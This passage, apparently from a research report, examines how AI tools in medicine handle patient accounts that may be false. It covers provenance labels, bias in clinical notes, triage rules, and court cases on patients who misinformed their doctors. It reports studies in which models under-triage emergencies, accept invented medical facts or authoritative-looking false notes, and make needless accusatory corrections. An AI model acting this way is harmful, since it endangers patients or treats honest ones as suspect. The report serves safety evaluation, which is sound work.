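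A summariser should probably first record what the patient said, then check it in a separate step. If a patient says, "I take no medicines, because a spray doesn't count," a model that does both at once may write only that he uses a spray. That is correct but leaves out why he said he takes no medicines. The next clinician needs to know that he thinks sprays don't count, because he may give her the same wrong answer.

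### Four states for a statement

A summary can prevent hardening if it labels every decisive statement with its source, its time and one of four states. A decisive statement is one that would change the decision if it were false. The source and time together are the statement's provenance.

"Reported" means the only source is the patient or someone speaking for him. "Observed" means a clinician saw or measured the finding. "Confirmed by record" means an independent document supports the claim, and the summary names the document and its date. "Contradicted" means two sources disagree, and the summary keeps both accounts until someone resolves the disagreement and signs for the decision.

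A summary should label a temperature the patient took alone at home as "reported", however exact the number. A copied statement should keep its original source and date, so that three copies still count as one answer. If nobody asked about something, the summary has to list it as "not asked", because readers can easily mistake an omission for a denial.

Here is the sildenafil patient's note written badly:

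> Man of 58 requesting sildenafil. No regular medicines, no heart disease. Blood pressure normal. No contraindications.

The last sentence is the worst because it reads like the result of an assessment, when it is a conclusion drawn from two unchecked answers. In the better version, the service has also searched a pharmacy database and watched him take his blood pressure on a video call.

| Statement | Source and time | State |
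|---|---|---|
| Takes no regular medicines | Patient, online form, 4 May, 09:12 | Contradicted: a pharmacy supplied a nitrate spray on 12 March (database search, 4 May, 09:15) |
| Has no heart disease | Patient, online form, 4 May, 09:12 | Reported |
| Blood pressure 138/84 | Pharmacist, who watched the reading on live video, 4 May, 10:05 | Observed |
| Is 58 years old | Passport, checked 4 May, 09:14 | Confirmed by record |

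> Two questions need to be settled before any supply: whether he still has the spray and when he last used it. He was not asked whether he uses nitrate tablets or patches.

The second note doesn't accuse him of lying, and the prescriber can see that she can't supply the drug yet, even if she doesn't know whether he lied. If the service couldn't access the database, the first line would be marked "reported", and she would still know that the prescription's safety depended on his answer to a form.

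The format also helps when the right information was recorded but didn't reach the people who needed it. In the Mackey case, a lawsuit over an incomplete medical history, one form contained a fact the doctors didn't have. A summary that listed the answer on that form beside the patient's other answers would have shown them the conflict.

Parts of this already exist. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, describe a system that writes hospital discharge summaries and links the text to similar passages in the patient's records, which it finds by measuring similarity, so that experts can review and correct the summaries. The link leads to where the model found a statement, but that passage may itself be a copy. If it reads "Medicines: none", the reviewer still has to trace it back to the telephone call.

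Finished summaries are hard to check automatically, especially for omissions. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of notes, one intact and one with a planted flaw. Depending on how the check was designed, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when something was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones.

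That detection rate is still low. A fixed list of decisive statements should make checking easier, since the checker would know in advance that a sildenafil note needs an entry on nitrates, with a source. No trial seems to have tested the four-state format as a whole, so the case for it rests on the errors it would make visible.

### When attribution turns into doubt

Attribution can also harm honest patients. "He reports severe pain" and "he claims severe pain" both name the source, but the second implies that the writer doesn't believe him. "Insists" and "adamant" often suggest the same doubt.

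The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they deserve. The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied the idea to illness. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* describes how a negative stereotype produces a "credibility deficit", which can damage or even destroy a person's standing as a source of information. According to *Medical misogyny*, the injustice can also happen before the person speaks, when a listener doesn't bother to ask.

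Clinicians use doubting words more often in notes about some groups of patients than others. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 13 million notes from one American health system. Only 0.82 per cent contained terms that undermined the patient's credibility, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". The odds of a note containing such terms were 29 per cent higher for Black patients than for white patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, addiction, severe mental illness and other factors. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to praise the patient as a good historian. Notes about Hispanic patients showed no clear difference overall, and notes about Asian patients contained fewer undermining terms.

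The group had found a similar pattern in an earlier study at a single clinic. They reported in 2021 that Black patients' notes contained more words expressing doubt, more quotation marks around patients' phrases and more expressions such as "she says she has a headache".

Neither study could establish which patients were telling the truth, so neither measures prejudice directly. But the gap in the larger study was widest for words about competence, such as "poor historian", where the odds were 50 per cent higher. A difference in how often patients lie would not explain that gap, and Beach and colleagues note that clinicians may call a patient a "poor historian" when they themselves failed to take a good history.

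Patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or psychotic depression face similar doubts. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records of Persons With and Without* compared the notes of 511 such patients with those of 511 matched patients. Doctors questioned the patient's credibility in 5.1 per cent of the first group's notes and 1.8 per cent of the second's.

These words can affect the next reader. *Words Matter* describes a 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues, in which medical students and junior doctors read one of two notes about a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Those who read the note with biased language thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioids. This is good evidence that a hostile note does harm, but only weak evidence about the effect of attribution alone, because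 the notes differed in many ways. Attribution was a minor difference. According to *Beyond Words*, one note described him arriving "with 10/10 pain" and the other "stating he has 10/10 pain".

The next reader may also be a model. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language in notes skews language models' decisions too. The language it covers includes doubt, meaning wording that implies a patient is untruthful, exaggerating or unreliable. One AI system can therefore pass a false "none" or an unfair "claims" on to another.

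### The same label for everyone

One way to remove doubting language is to remove attribution altogether. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) come close to recommending this in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt in Hospital Admission*. They suggest "She took all her medications" as a more neutral wording for "She reports taking all her medications". They searched 54,936 hospital admission notes for 13 terms that they regard as expressing doubt, and found at least one in 71 per cent of the notes. The odds of finding one were 21 per cent higher for Black patients than for white patients.

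If the patient didn't take them, that rewrite presents the patient's false report as fact. The 71 per cent also consists mostly of ordinary attribution. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42 per cent of the notes, while "claims" appeared in 0.27 per cent. Beach and colleagues excluded quotation marks and phrases like "she says" from their larger study because clinicians often use them without implying doubt.

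Research on AI drafts has a similar problem. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. Words from a list of stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4 per cent of the drafts and 24.0 per cent of the final versions, and the researchers conclude that editing can add stigma. Clinicians most often added "states" (1,176 times), followed by "apparently" (853 times). "Apparently" does sound sceptical, but some clinicians who added "states" may have been restoring an attribution that the AI scribe had dropped. A word count can't distinguish those edits from ones that added stigma.

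A better rule is to use the same neutral verb for every self-report. If clinicians write "reports" more often for patients they distrust, the word becomes a hint about the patient. Software can avoid this by using the word for every patient, so that it indicates only where the information came from.

Beach and colleagues don't want to stop clinicians from recording that a patient may be untruthful or mistaken. Under this rule, clinicians can still record justified doubt by writing down the evidence in the four-state format, for example that the patient reports no medicines but a pharmacy supplied a nitrate spray in March. Instead of "poor historian", Beach and colleagues suggest "patient is uncertain of some details", which is more specific and less insulting. A model's guess that someone is lying doesn't belong in the note, because lie detectors are often wrong.

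The obvious objection is that people stop reading a label that is on everything. The use of "denies" in medicine gives this some support. Doctors write it so routinely that Du and colleagues could class it with "absent", and probably few readers of "denies chest pain" consider that the patient might be hiding something. If "reported" appeared thirty times in every note, readers would stop noticing it too.

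The format avoids some of this by labelling only decisive statements. Fox and colleagues' lists averaged about 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, depending on the source of the recordings. A summary could put most of them under one heading, "Reported by the patient", and attach a flag (a visible note that a statement is unconfirmed, contradicted or decisive for the conclusion) to only three or four. The software would store the source of each remaining statement for anyone who wanted to check it. A trial would need to test whether clinicians would keep reading three or four flags month after month.

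What gets flagged must depend on the decision, not on the person. The summary for every man who orders sildenafil should flag nitrates. If a clinician could add the flag only for men she found suspicious, the bias would return, even though the flag itself would look neutral.

Even with fixed rules, the states won't be spread evenly across patients. An interpreter's mistake can create a contradiction, so the source line should read "patient, through an interpreter" where that applies. People with long records will have more contradictions, and people without a regular doctor will have fewer statements that a record can confirm. Readers could easily take "reported" to mean "doubtful" and trust patients less for having few records.

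No document can confirm some statements, such as how much a person hurts, so "reported" is also the best status they can have. A prescriber can reasonably hold back sildenafil until she has settled the question of the spray, but it would be unreasonable to hold back pain relief from a patient with sickle cell disease until his pain is "confirmed by record".

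## Giving advice and setting urgency when the account may be false

A summary can record "takes no nitrates" as the customer's unchecked statement, but someone still has to decide whether to supply the sildenafil. A service that refused to act on unconfirmed statements would turn away almost everyone, but ignoring the doubt would eventually harm a customer. A short calculation can settle many of these cases.

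### When a doubt is worth acting on

Let q be the chance that a decisive statement is false, L the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the precaution to every user who goes through it. The service should check, warn or escalate (pass the case to a person) when

q × L > c.

The earlier verification rule had a separate term for how often a check succeeds. Here L already accounts for that, so the same formula can compare a database search with a line of text on a screen.

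In the sildenafil case, suppose that 2 per cent of applicants take nitrates and that 30 per cent of those deny it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 applicants, 20 take nitrates and 6 of them say they don't. The other 980 truthfully say the same, so q is 6/986, or about 0.6 per cent. If a search of pharmacy records prevents a loss of 1,000 for each false denial and imposes a loss of 1 per applicant, measured in the same unit, then q × L is 6.1, which is well above 1, and the search is clearly worthwhile.

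Nobody knows the true q for sildenafil customers, but the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. The search is worthwhile as long as q is above 0.1 per cent, and q would fall that low only if about 19 in 20 nitrate users told the truth. The rule also covers honest mistakes, because the service doesn't need to know who lied. If two more men in the thousand forgot about their spray or didn't think it counted, q would rise to 8/988, or 0.8 per cent.

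Other precautions differ in their drawbacks and in how much harm they prevent. In the table, the warning changes the mind of one liar in five, so its L is only 200.

| Precaution | Cost per applicant (c) | Loss prevented per false denial (L) | q × L | Worthwhile for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on the screen | 0.02 | 200 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Search of pharmacy records | 1 | 1,000 | 6.1 | Yes |
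| Call from a pharmacist | 10 | 1,000 | 6.1 | No |

The call isn't worth making for the average applicant, but it clearly is for a few. If the search finds a recent nitrate prescription, q might rise to a third, which makes the call's expected benefit about 330 against a burden of 10. The search is also still worth doing after the warning. Once the warning has persuaded one liar in five, q is still about 0.5 per cent, and the search's expected benefit is nearly five times its burden.

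A company could also misuse the formula by estimating q separately for a group, such as people with a psychiatric diagnosis, and applying the checks only to them. Such estimates would often come from the kind of biased notes described earlier, and they would harm honest patients in the group. It seems better to set q based on the question, and to raise it for one person only on evidence about that person, such as the prescription.

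### Advice that doesn't depend on who is lying

Some precautions suit honest and dishonest users equally well. The simplest is to make the advice conditional on the fact it depends on. A chatbot could reply, "Sildenafil may be an option, but only if you haven't used a nitrate spray, tablet or patch. If you have, don't take it, and ask your doctor what else would work." An honest user can read this in a few seconds. The warning may remind a man of a spray he forgot to mention, and if he lied about it, he can decide not to take the drug without admitting the lie.

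Conditional advice raises the liar's estimate of C, the harm he would suffer from being believed, in the earlier inequality (lying is worthwhile when p × B > C). It doesn't change p, the lie's chance of success. The advice will probably work best on people who underestimate the danger and hardly at all on a man who has taken the combination before and felt fine.

A reply has to state its conditions next to its conclusion, and it can't have many. One or two that would reverse the advice are enough. Participants in the Oxford experiment often failed to pick the right suggestion from those a chatbot offered, and a reply with eight conditions would give a user much the same task.

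Showing everyone a warning is even easier, and it avoids accusing anyone. But each reader has to realise that the warning applies to him. "Do not combine with nitrates" is useless to a man who knows his medicine only as "my angina spray", so the warning should describe the medicine in words he would use. A warning can also limit the harm when a lie succeeds. A man who gets chest pain after taking sildenafil must tell the ambulance crew he has taken it, because they might otherwise give him a nitrate. He needs to know this whether or not he told the truth on the form.

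A model can also name the one answer that would change its conclusion, such as by saying, "I'd advise against this drug if you had used anything for chest pain." This shows the user which answer the advice depends on, but it can also teach them what to say. In the sinusitis scenario that Peng and colleagues used, if a chatbot explained that it would recommend antibiotics after ten days of illness, the patient would have a reason to claim ten days.

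It is better to be open about nitrates, because every label already carries the warning and the man reading it is the person most at risk. When a false answer would mainly give someone access to something scarce or harmful to others, the model should ask for the facts first and explain the threshold later, if at all.

Handing a case over to a person helps only if that person can find out more than the model could. A pharmacist might do this by opening the dispensing record or watching a blood pressure reading being taken. If she only reads the same chat and presses "approve", she has no more information than the model did, though her signature may make the decision look safer. The model should therefore tell her what is still unknown ("nitrate use not confirmed") and give her a way to check it.

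### Urgency can rise on the patient's word alone

In triage, understating symptoms does much more harm than exaggerating them. A sensible rule is therefore to let a patient's own account raise their urgency freely, but lower it only with support such as a measurement, an examination or a record.

A model can set urgency by comparing the expected harm of believing an account with the harm of keeping the case urgent. Suppose a patient reports chest pain and then says it has gone. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the reassurance is false, and acting on a false reassurance does 1,000 units of harm, then believing it carries an expected harm of 50 units. Keeping the case urgent does perhaps 20 units of harm, so the case should stay urgent.

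Suppose another patient says that a mild headache has become the worst of his life. Even if 30 per cent of such reports are exaggerated and each of those wastes an appointment worth 20, the average loss is 6 per report. A check that costs 10 per report isn't worthwhile, and it would also delay care in real emergencies.

Triage tools make serious mistakes, both underestimating and overestimating urgency. In the test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. It recommended that patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure be seen in 24 to 48 hours, according to Pulse. It also identified only 35 per cent of non-urgent cases correctly.

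OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Some of the failures probably came from the multiple-choice format, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed. But the tool sometimes had the relevant facts. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), in one asthma scenario it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

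epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that the remarks from family or friends in this experiment shifted advice markedly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That overstates the case for the asymmetric rule, since only about half of the shifts were in that direction. Still, a friend's opinion that it is probably nothing is a good example of what shouldn't count as support.

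Many mild cases are already rated too high, but the rule needn't make this worse, because it doesn't raise anyone's urgency by default. It only prevents lowering urgency when nothing but the patient's word supports doing so. Real findings can still lower it, as normal test results did in the mild cases in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment.

People who exaggerate to be seen sooner do more serious harm. Suppose a clinic has 12 urgent appointments a day and 10 patients who need one. If 5 others exaggerate and the clinic can't tell them apart, 15 people compete for the 12 appointments, and on average 2 of the 10 urgent patients don't get one. An exaggerated report then does much more harm than wasting an appointment. If the average loss rises from 20 to 100, a check that itself causes a loss of 10 prevents an expected loss of 30 and becomes worthwhile.

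A clinic can keep most of the rule's benefit by using patients' reports to decide how soon to assess them, rather than how soon to treat them. Everyone who reports an alarming symptom gets a call from a nurse within minutes, and the nurse decides who gets the appointment. A patient who exaggerates then gets only a phone call, which is worth less than an appointment. This also protects against people who exaggerate for other reasons. For example, a clinician can see a patient who reports a pain score of 9 sooner without prescribing an opioid on the basis of that score.

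### Whether models notice contradictions

Sometimes the conversation itself gives reason to doubt the account. If a customer denies taking medicines and later mentions a spray, q jumps, and the model only has to notice the contradiction. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CPB-Bench, a set of 692 medical dialogues made up of real online consultations in Chinese and role-plays in English. In each, a patient who isn't trying to deceive anyone contradicts himself, states a medical falsehood, proposes his own diagnosis or resists the recommended care.

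Eleven models each wrote the doctor's next reply in 692 dialogues. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed 189, about 2.5 per cent of all replies. The true number may be higher, since the reviewers saw only the replies GPT-4o had flagged. Contradictions were the hardest to handle, occurring in 91 of the dialogues but accounting for 100 of the failures. The models mishandled about one contradiction in ten. GPT-5 failed twice, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, failed 68 times.

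In one dialogue, a doctor asks whether a baby has had any new foods. The parent says they added a little millet porridge, then says they haven't added anything. A careful doctor would ask which is true. The models that failed usually picked one of the two statements and carried on. When a simulated patient continued the conversation after each of the 189 failures, the models corrected only 4.

Li and colleagues then edited real dialogues to create sharper contradictions about whether the patient had a symptom or illness. The statement that the patient was healthy came first in half the test and last in the other half. The order changed how the models failed. The counts below cover ten models' failures.

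| How the model failed | Illness mentioned last | Illness mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed the patient was ill | 175 | 80 |
| Assumed the patient was well | 21 | 63 |
| Ignored the contradiction | 42 | 88 |
| Tried to accept both statements | 9 | 19 |

The models seem to have leaned towards whatever the patient said last. This is fairly harmless when the last statement is the alarming one, but dangerous when a patient reports a symptom and then takes it back. People who regret mentioning chest pain, or who want to avoid being sent to hospital, will naturally do this. The asymmetric rule would keep the urgency high in such cases.

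A second test used numbers that contradict the patient's description. It was based on a dialogue in which a patient says his blood sugar is under control at 800, which is far outside the normal range. Li and colleagues put 50 abnormal values into similar conversations. GPT-4 let 31 of them pass without comment or correction, while the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash let 9 and 2 pass. In most failures, the model reassured the patient or changed the subject. People who minimise a problem often still give an accurate number, so a model that notices the contradiction could catch some of these cases. Current models have probably improved further.

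### Telling a model to be careful

To address these problems, Li and colleagues wrote instructions telling the model what the four behaviours are and how to respond to each. They tested the instructions on the difficult dialogues and on 352 ordinary ones. Some of the starting figures are higher than before because GPT-4o did the counting without human confirmation this time.

| Model | Failures: before | Failures: after | Needless corrections: before | Needless corrections: after |
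|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 10 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A correction was needless if, for example, the model told a patient he had contradicted himself when he had not, or warned him against self-diagnosis when he had only described his symptoms.

Whether the instructions are worth using depends on how common difficult patients are. Suppose they make up 100 of a service's 1,000 consultations. At GPT-4's rates, the instructions would prevent about 4 failures among those 100 (100 × 29/692) and cause about 107 needless corrections among the other 900 (900 × 42/352), or about 26 needless corrections for each failure prevented. That is worthwhile if the failures are missed emergencies, but not if they are minor misunderstandings about food. The ratio is rough,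 because human reviewers judged GPT-4o's verdicts right only about 78 per cent of the time.

Needless corrections can also do harm, because patients who feel accused may say less. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), another test of how models conduct consultations, deducts points for questions that sound aggressive or judgmental.

Other ways of prompting did worse. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its failures from 30 to 40. Having a model analyse the patient's last message before replying cut GPT-4's failures to 8 but raised GPT-5's from 3 to 11. Asking a model to review its own draft had mixed results.

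A shorter, more general reminder has made models less likely to accept invented facts. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 case descriptions, each containing one made-up detail, such as a disease or laboratory test. On average, the models accepted or elaborated on the detail in 66 per cent of their answers. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the models' output less random had no clear effect.

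In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". The average reduction was a third, though GPT-4o's was more than half. The scoring was also lenient in one respect, since a model could pass without pointing out the error. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as safe if it left the false detail out.

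Every description contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't measure how often the reminder makes a model doubt a true description. Given Li and colleagues' results, deployers should test for this before adding their own reminder.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found the same effect. By default, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invention in 65 per cent of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt the figure fell to 7.67 per cent, and GPT-5 was apparently much better than GPT-4o at being sceptical when asked.

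*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a related experiment on unsafe instructions rather than false facts. Reminders to verify or escalate cut harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent across 20 open-weight models.

How a false claim is written also affects whether a model accepts it. In a larger study by the same group, researchers added a false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. Several models accepted a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Models accepted errors in such notes more often than errors in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* also reports that appeals to authority increased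 acceptance. A model may therefore be more likely to believe a customer who writes "my cardiologist has cleared me for this" than one who only says he is healthy.

These reminders work by getting a model to check a claim against its medical knowledge. That can expose a disease that doesn't exist, but not a user's false claim to take no nitrates. For the sildenafil seller, a specific instruction to ask about chest-pain medicines and to say that any advice applies only if the user takes no nitrates should be more useful than a general warning to be careful.

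### Confidence when the input is poor

A model can't reasonably be more certain of its advice than of the statement the advice depends on. Suppose a man says he doesn't take nitrates and asks whether he can safely combine sildenafil with his other medicines. If 0.6 per cent of such denials are false, the model should be at most 99.4 per cent confident that he can. Where 30 per cent of claimants feign symptoms, it should be much less confident in a conclusion based only on the symptoms they report.

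Models don't seem to make this adjustment reliably. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a false finding led models to give the wrong diagnosis a higher probability. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified. Scale Labs, the company that published the test, reports that the best system was 76.1 per cent accurate.

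This evidence is indirect, because the difficulty in those cases was that the record was inconclusive, not that the patient lied. A direct test would give a model the same statement twice, once as the patient's word and once as a confirmed record, and compare the confidence it states each time.

In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrasing ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

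The doubt in that experiment was about the system's answer. Doubt about a user's account needs more tact, and "I can't confirm which medicines you take" is more accurate and less insulting than "I'm not sure I believe you". Clinicians may be harder to influence. The forensic experts whom Niesten and colleagues studied barely changed their suspicions after seeing reassuring test scores, so a percentage shown without explanation beside a patient's statement might have little effect on a clinician's judgment.

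### Flags that people act on

In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were right, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But a clinician who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. Busy visits with very sick patients also produce more reminders, so the reminders may not explain the whole decline. If they do, three extra flags would cut the chance that a clinician acts on the important one to about a third of what it was (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The downside c of a flag therefore includes the attention it takes from the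 other flags.

A useful flag identifies the doubtful statement and what the reader should do about it. For example, a pharmacist can read "Says he takes no nitrates; pharmacy supplied a spray on 12 March; ask before supplying" in a few seconds and know what to ask the patient. "Patient-reported information may be inaccurate" is true of every patient and gives the pharmacist nothing to act on.

A flag also has to be rare enough that people still read it. If the sildenafil service sent its pharmacist a flag for every unconfirmed denial, she would see 986 flags for every 1,000 applicants, and 6 would be right. If software first searched the pharmacy records, with the accuracy assumed earlier, and flagged only the men for whom it found a nitrate prescription, she would see about 15 flags, and about 5 would be right. Where no search is possible, the nitrate flag has to appear on every order, and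 the service should keep other flags off the page.

A flag can be specific and still appear in the wrong cases. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that the message appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. Deployers can find such faults only by testing a flag both in cases where it should appear and in cases where it shouldn't.

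Counting how often staff act on each flag is a good way to find useless ones, but a low count doesn't always justify removing a flag. If a flag changes one decision in 200 and prevents a loss of 1,000 when it does, it is worth an average of 5 each time it appears, which may far outweigh the few seconds it takes to read.

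## Who is responsible when a false account leads to harm

Suppose the 58-year-old man denies using nitrates, takes the sildenafil he ordered and collapses. He might sue the pharmacist who approved the order, the company that runs the website or the developer of the model that questioned him, and each could reply that he lied. No court seems to have decided such a case about a language model yet, but American courts have long heard cases in which patients misinformed their doctors. The doctors often plead contributory negligence, the defence that the patient's own carelessness helped cause the injury.

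### Patients who misinformed their doctors

In October 1973 Laura Clark entered Greenview Hospital in Kentucky for a breast biopsy. She was taking Lasix, a diuretic that can deplete the body's potassium, and low potassium makes cardiac arrest under anaesthesia more likely. She told a nurse about the drug, and the nurse wrote it on an admission form. That night a surgeon and an anaesthetist separately took her history. Both later testified that she had denied taking any medicine, and the anaesthetist testified that she had also denied having heart disease. Her heart stopped during the operation, and she suffered massive brain damage.

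In *MacKey v. Greenview Hospital, Inc.* (1979), the Kentucky Court of Appeals rejected an appeal on behalf of a patient after a jury had cleared her doctors and the hospital. The judges gave doctors the main responsibility for obtaining a complete history, because patients often don't know which facts matter. A patient needn't diagnose herself or volunteer information, and she can expect doctors to ask the right questions. But she is negligent if a reasonably prudent person would have known that her answers were false and misleading. If the doctors questioned her carelessly, she is negligent only if she knew they were unaware of a dangerous condition and unreasonably kept quiet about it.

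This test doesn't require a lie. Clark had told the nurse about the Lasix only hours earlier, which would be odd for someone trying to hide it. The evidence that she knew about her heart disease was circumstantial. She'd had severe chest pain two weeks before, and there was evidence that she took nitroglycerine, a nitrate like the one in the sildenafil example. The judges thought this was enough for a jury to find that she knew, or should have known, about her heart disease and had misled her doctors.

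The nurse's form was the family's best argument. Nurses had designed it for their own use, and two of them used it on the morning of the operation. But when Clark's heart stopped, the anaesthetist in the operating room and a colleague went through her chart page by page, and both testified that the form wasn't there. The judges said there would have been a "strong case" for applying the doctrine of last clear chance if there had been evidence that the form was in the chart. The doctrine lets a careless person recover damages if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm. In that case, the anaesthetist could still have read the form after Clark was unconscious and unable to correct her answers.

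Panique (2003), in *Can Patients Contribute to Medical Negligence?*, concludes from the case that the doctors had no binding duty to examine the nurse's form, but the judges did not go that far. The trial court had told the jury that a careful doctor considers the hospital's records. The appeal judges also left open whether a patient's false history protects a doctor who should have known the truth from another source. They pointed to an earlier case in which a surgical team removed the wrong patient's thyroid. She had answered to someone else's name, but she was wearing an identification bracelet, and the hospital could not blame her.

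Pamela Waggoner won her case although she had given wrong information. In 2002 she told a plastic surgeon's office in Indiana that her last mammogram had been in May 2000, when it had been in February 1997. The surgeon operated on her breasts without ordering a new mammogram, found a piece of firm tissue and later learned that it was cancer. Because no scan from before the operation showed where the rest of the tumour might be, an oncologist recommended removing the breast.

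Pamela Waggoner gave the wrong date for her last mammogram, and her surgeon wanted the jury to consider contributory negligence. The trial judge refused. The Indiana Court of Appeals upheld the refusal in *Monica Joyner-Wentland, M.D. v. Pamela J. Waggoner* (2008), leaving Waggoner with $1.25 million, the legal maximum. Guidelines recommended a yearly mammogram for women her age, so she was overdue by both the date she gave and the true date. She was also overdue under the surgeon's own two-year policy, and the surgeon offered no evidence that knowing the true date would have changed what the surgeon did. Waggoner's mistake was honest, but the same reasoning would apply to a lie that didn't affect the surgeon's actions, because it wouldn't have caused the injury.

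Mary Ray gave her doctor in Minnesota false details about work, not about her health. She told him that she was a secretary at the university and that her husband was an accountant there, when she had a different job at the university and her husband was unemployed. After a routine test in August 1962 came back "suspicious for malignancy", the doctor tried for months to reach her by telephone, but she had moved to a flat without one. She testified that she had given his office her new address and that he could have written to her at any time.

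In *Ray v. Wagner* (1970), the jury found for the doctor. The Minnesota Supreme Court let the verdict stand, but the judges admitted that they might well have decided otherwise as jurors. The case supports doctors much less than the Kentucky case does, because a patient has little reason to think that a slightly wrong job title could delay a cancer diagnosis.

These cases make the wording of the form very important for the man who wants sildenafil. If it explained the danger and asked plainly about sprays, tablets and patches for chest pain, he knew that his "no" was false and that the seller was relying on it. If it asked only about "regular medicines", he could argue that the seller had failed to ask properly and that an occasional spray isn't regular. His case would still be weak if he knew about the danger and realised that the seller didn't know about his spray. But if the seller would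 have sent the drug whatever he answered, his lie made no difference and is no defence for the seller, just as Waggoner's wrong date was no defence.

How much a patient who was partly at fault can recover depends on the state. When Waggoner sued, Indiana still barred malpractice patients from recovering anything if their contributory negligence had helped cause the injury. Kentucky had the same rule when Clark's family lost, but its Supreme Court replaced it in *Hilen v. Hays* (1984) with comparative negligence, under which a jury divides the fault. If the man's losses came to $100,000 and a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on him, he would get nothing under the old rule and $40,000 under the new one.

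### When the listener can read every form

A model connected to the hospital's records could have compared the nurse's form with Clark's answers in seconds. The question the Kentucky judges left open would then decide many cases. A clinic that has given a model the whole record would struggle to argue that it couldn't be expected to check one page.

Access to records also changes what a patient needs to volunteer. Under the Kentucky test, a patient whose doctor asked carelessly is negligent only if he knows the doctor is unaware of the danger. A man who has connected his medical records to a chatbot may reasonably assume the chatbot has his nitrate prescription. If the connection failed or the record was incomplete, he may have kept quiet without trying to hide anything. A deployer can prevent this misunderstanding by showing him which records the model received.

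A seller might connect its model to as few records as possible to avoid learning inconvenient facts. That would be a poor defence if courts ask what the seller should have known, as well as what it knew. As searching pharmacy records becomes cheap and common, sellers will find it harder to argue that a careful seller would have skipped the search.

A model can read every form on file, but some forms may be wrong and some prescriptions are out of date. If the model finds a conflict, it should therefore ask about it, as a tax adviser must under Circular 230, rather than simply refuse the drug. It would be unreasonable to hold a clinic liable for missing an ambiguous remark in thousands of pages, but it would be more reasonable if the clinic missed a clear line such as "takes Lasix" before an operation.

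A model may also have a heavier duty to ask than its makers would like. The Kentucky judges cited a 1962 Louisiana case in which a patient fell during an X-ray examination. She was being examined partly to find out why she had fainted, but nobody in the radiology department asked her about it. The court held the radiologist's insurer liable because a specialist knows what information matters and a patient can't be expected to. A chatbot with a doctor's knowledge of drug interactions has the same advantage over its users. It is unclear whether it has the same duty, because a consumer chatbot has no licence and its maker usually denies that it gives medical care.

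Some plaintiffs now dispute that denial directly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. Most plaintiffs instead argue that the chatbot is a defective product.

### Product liability in Europe and America

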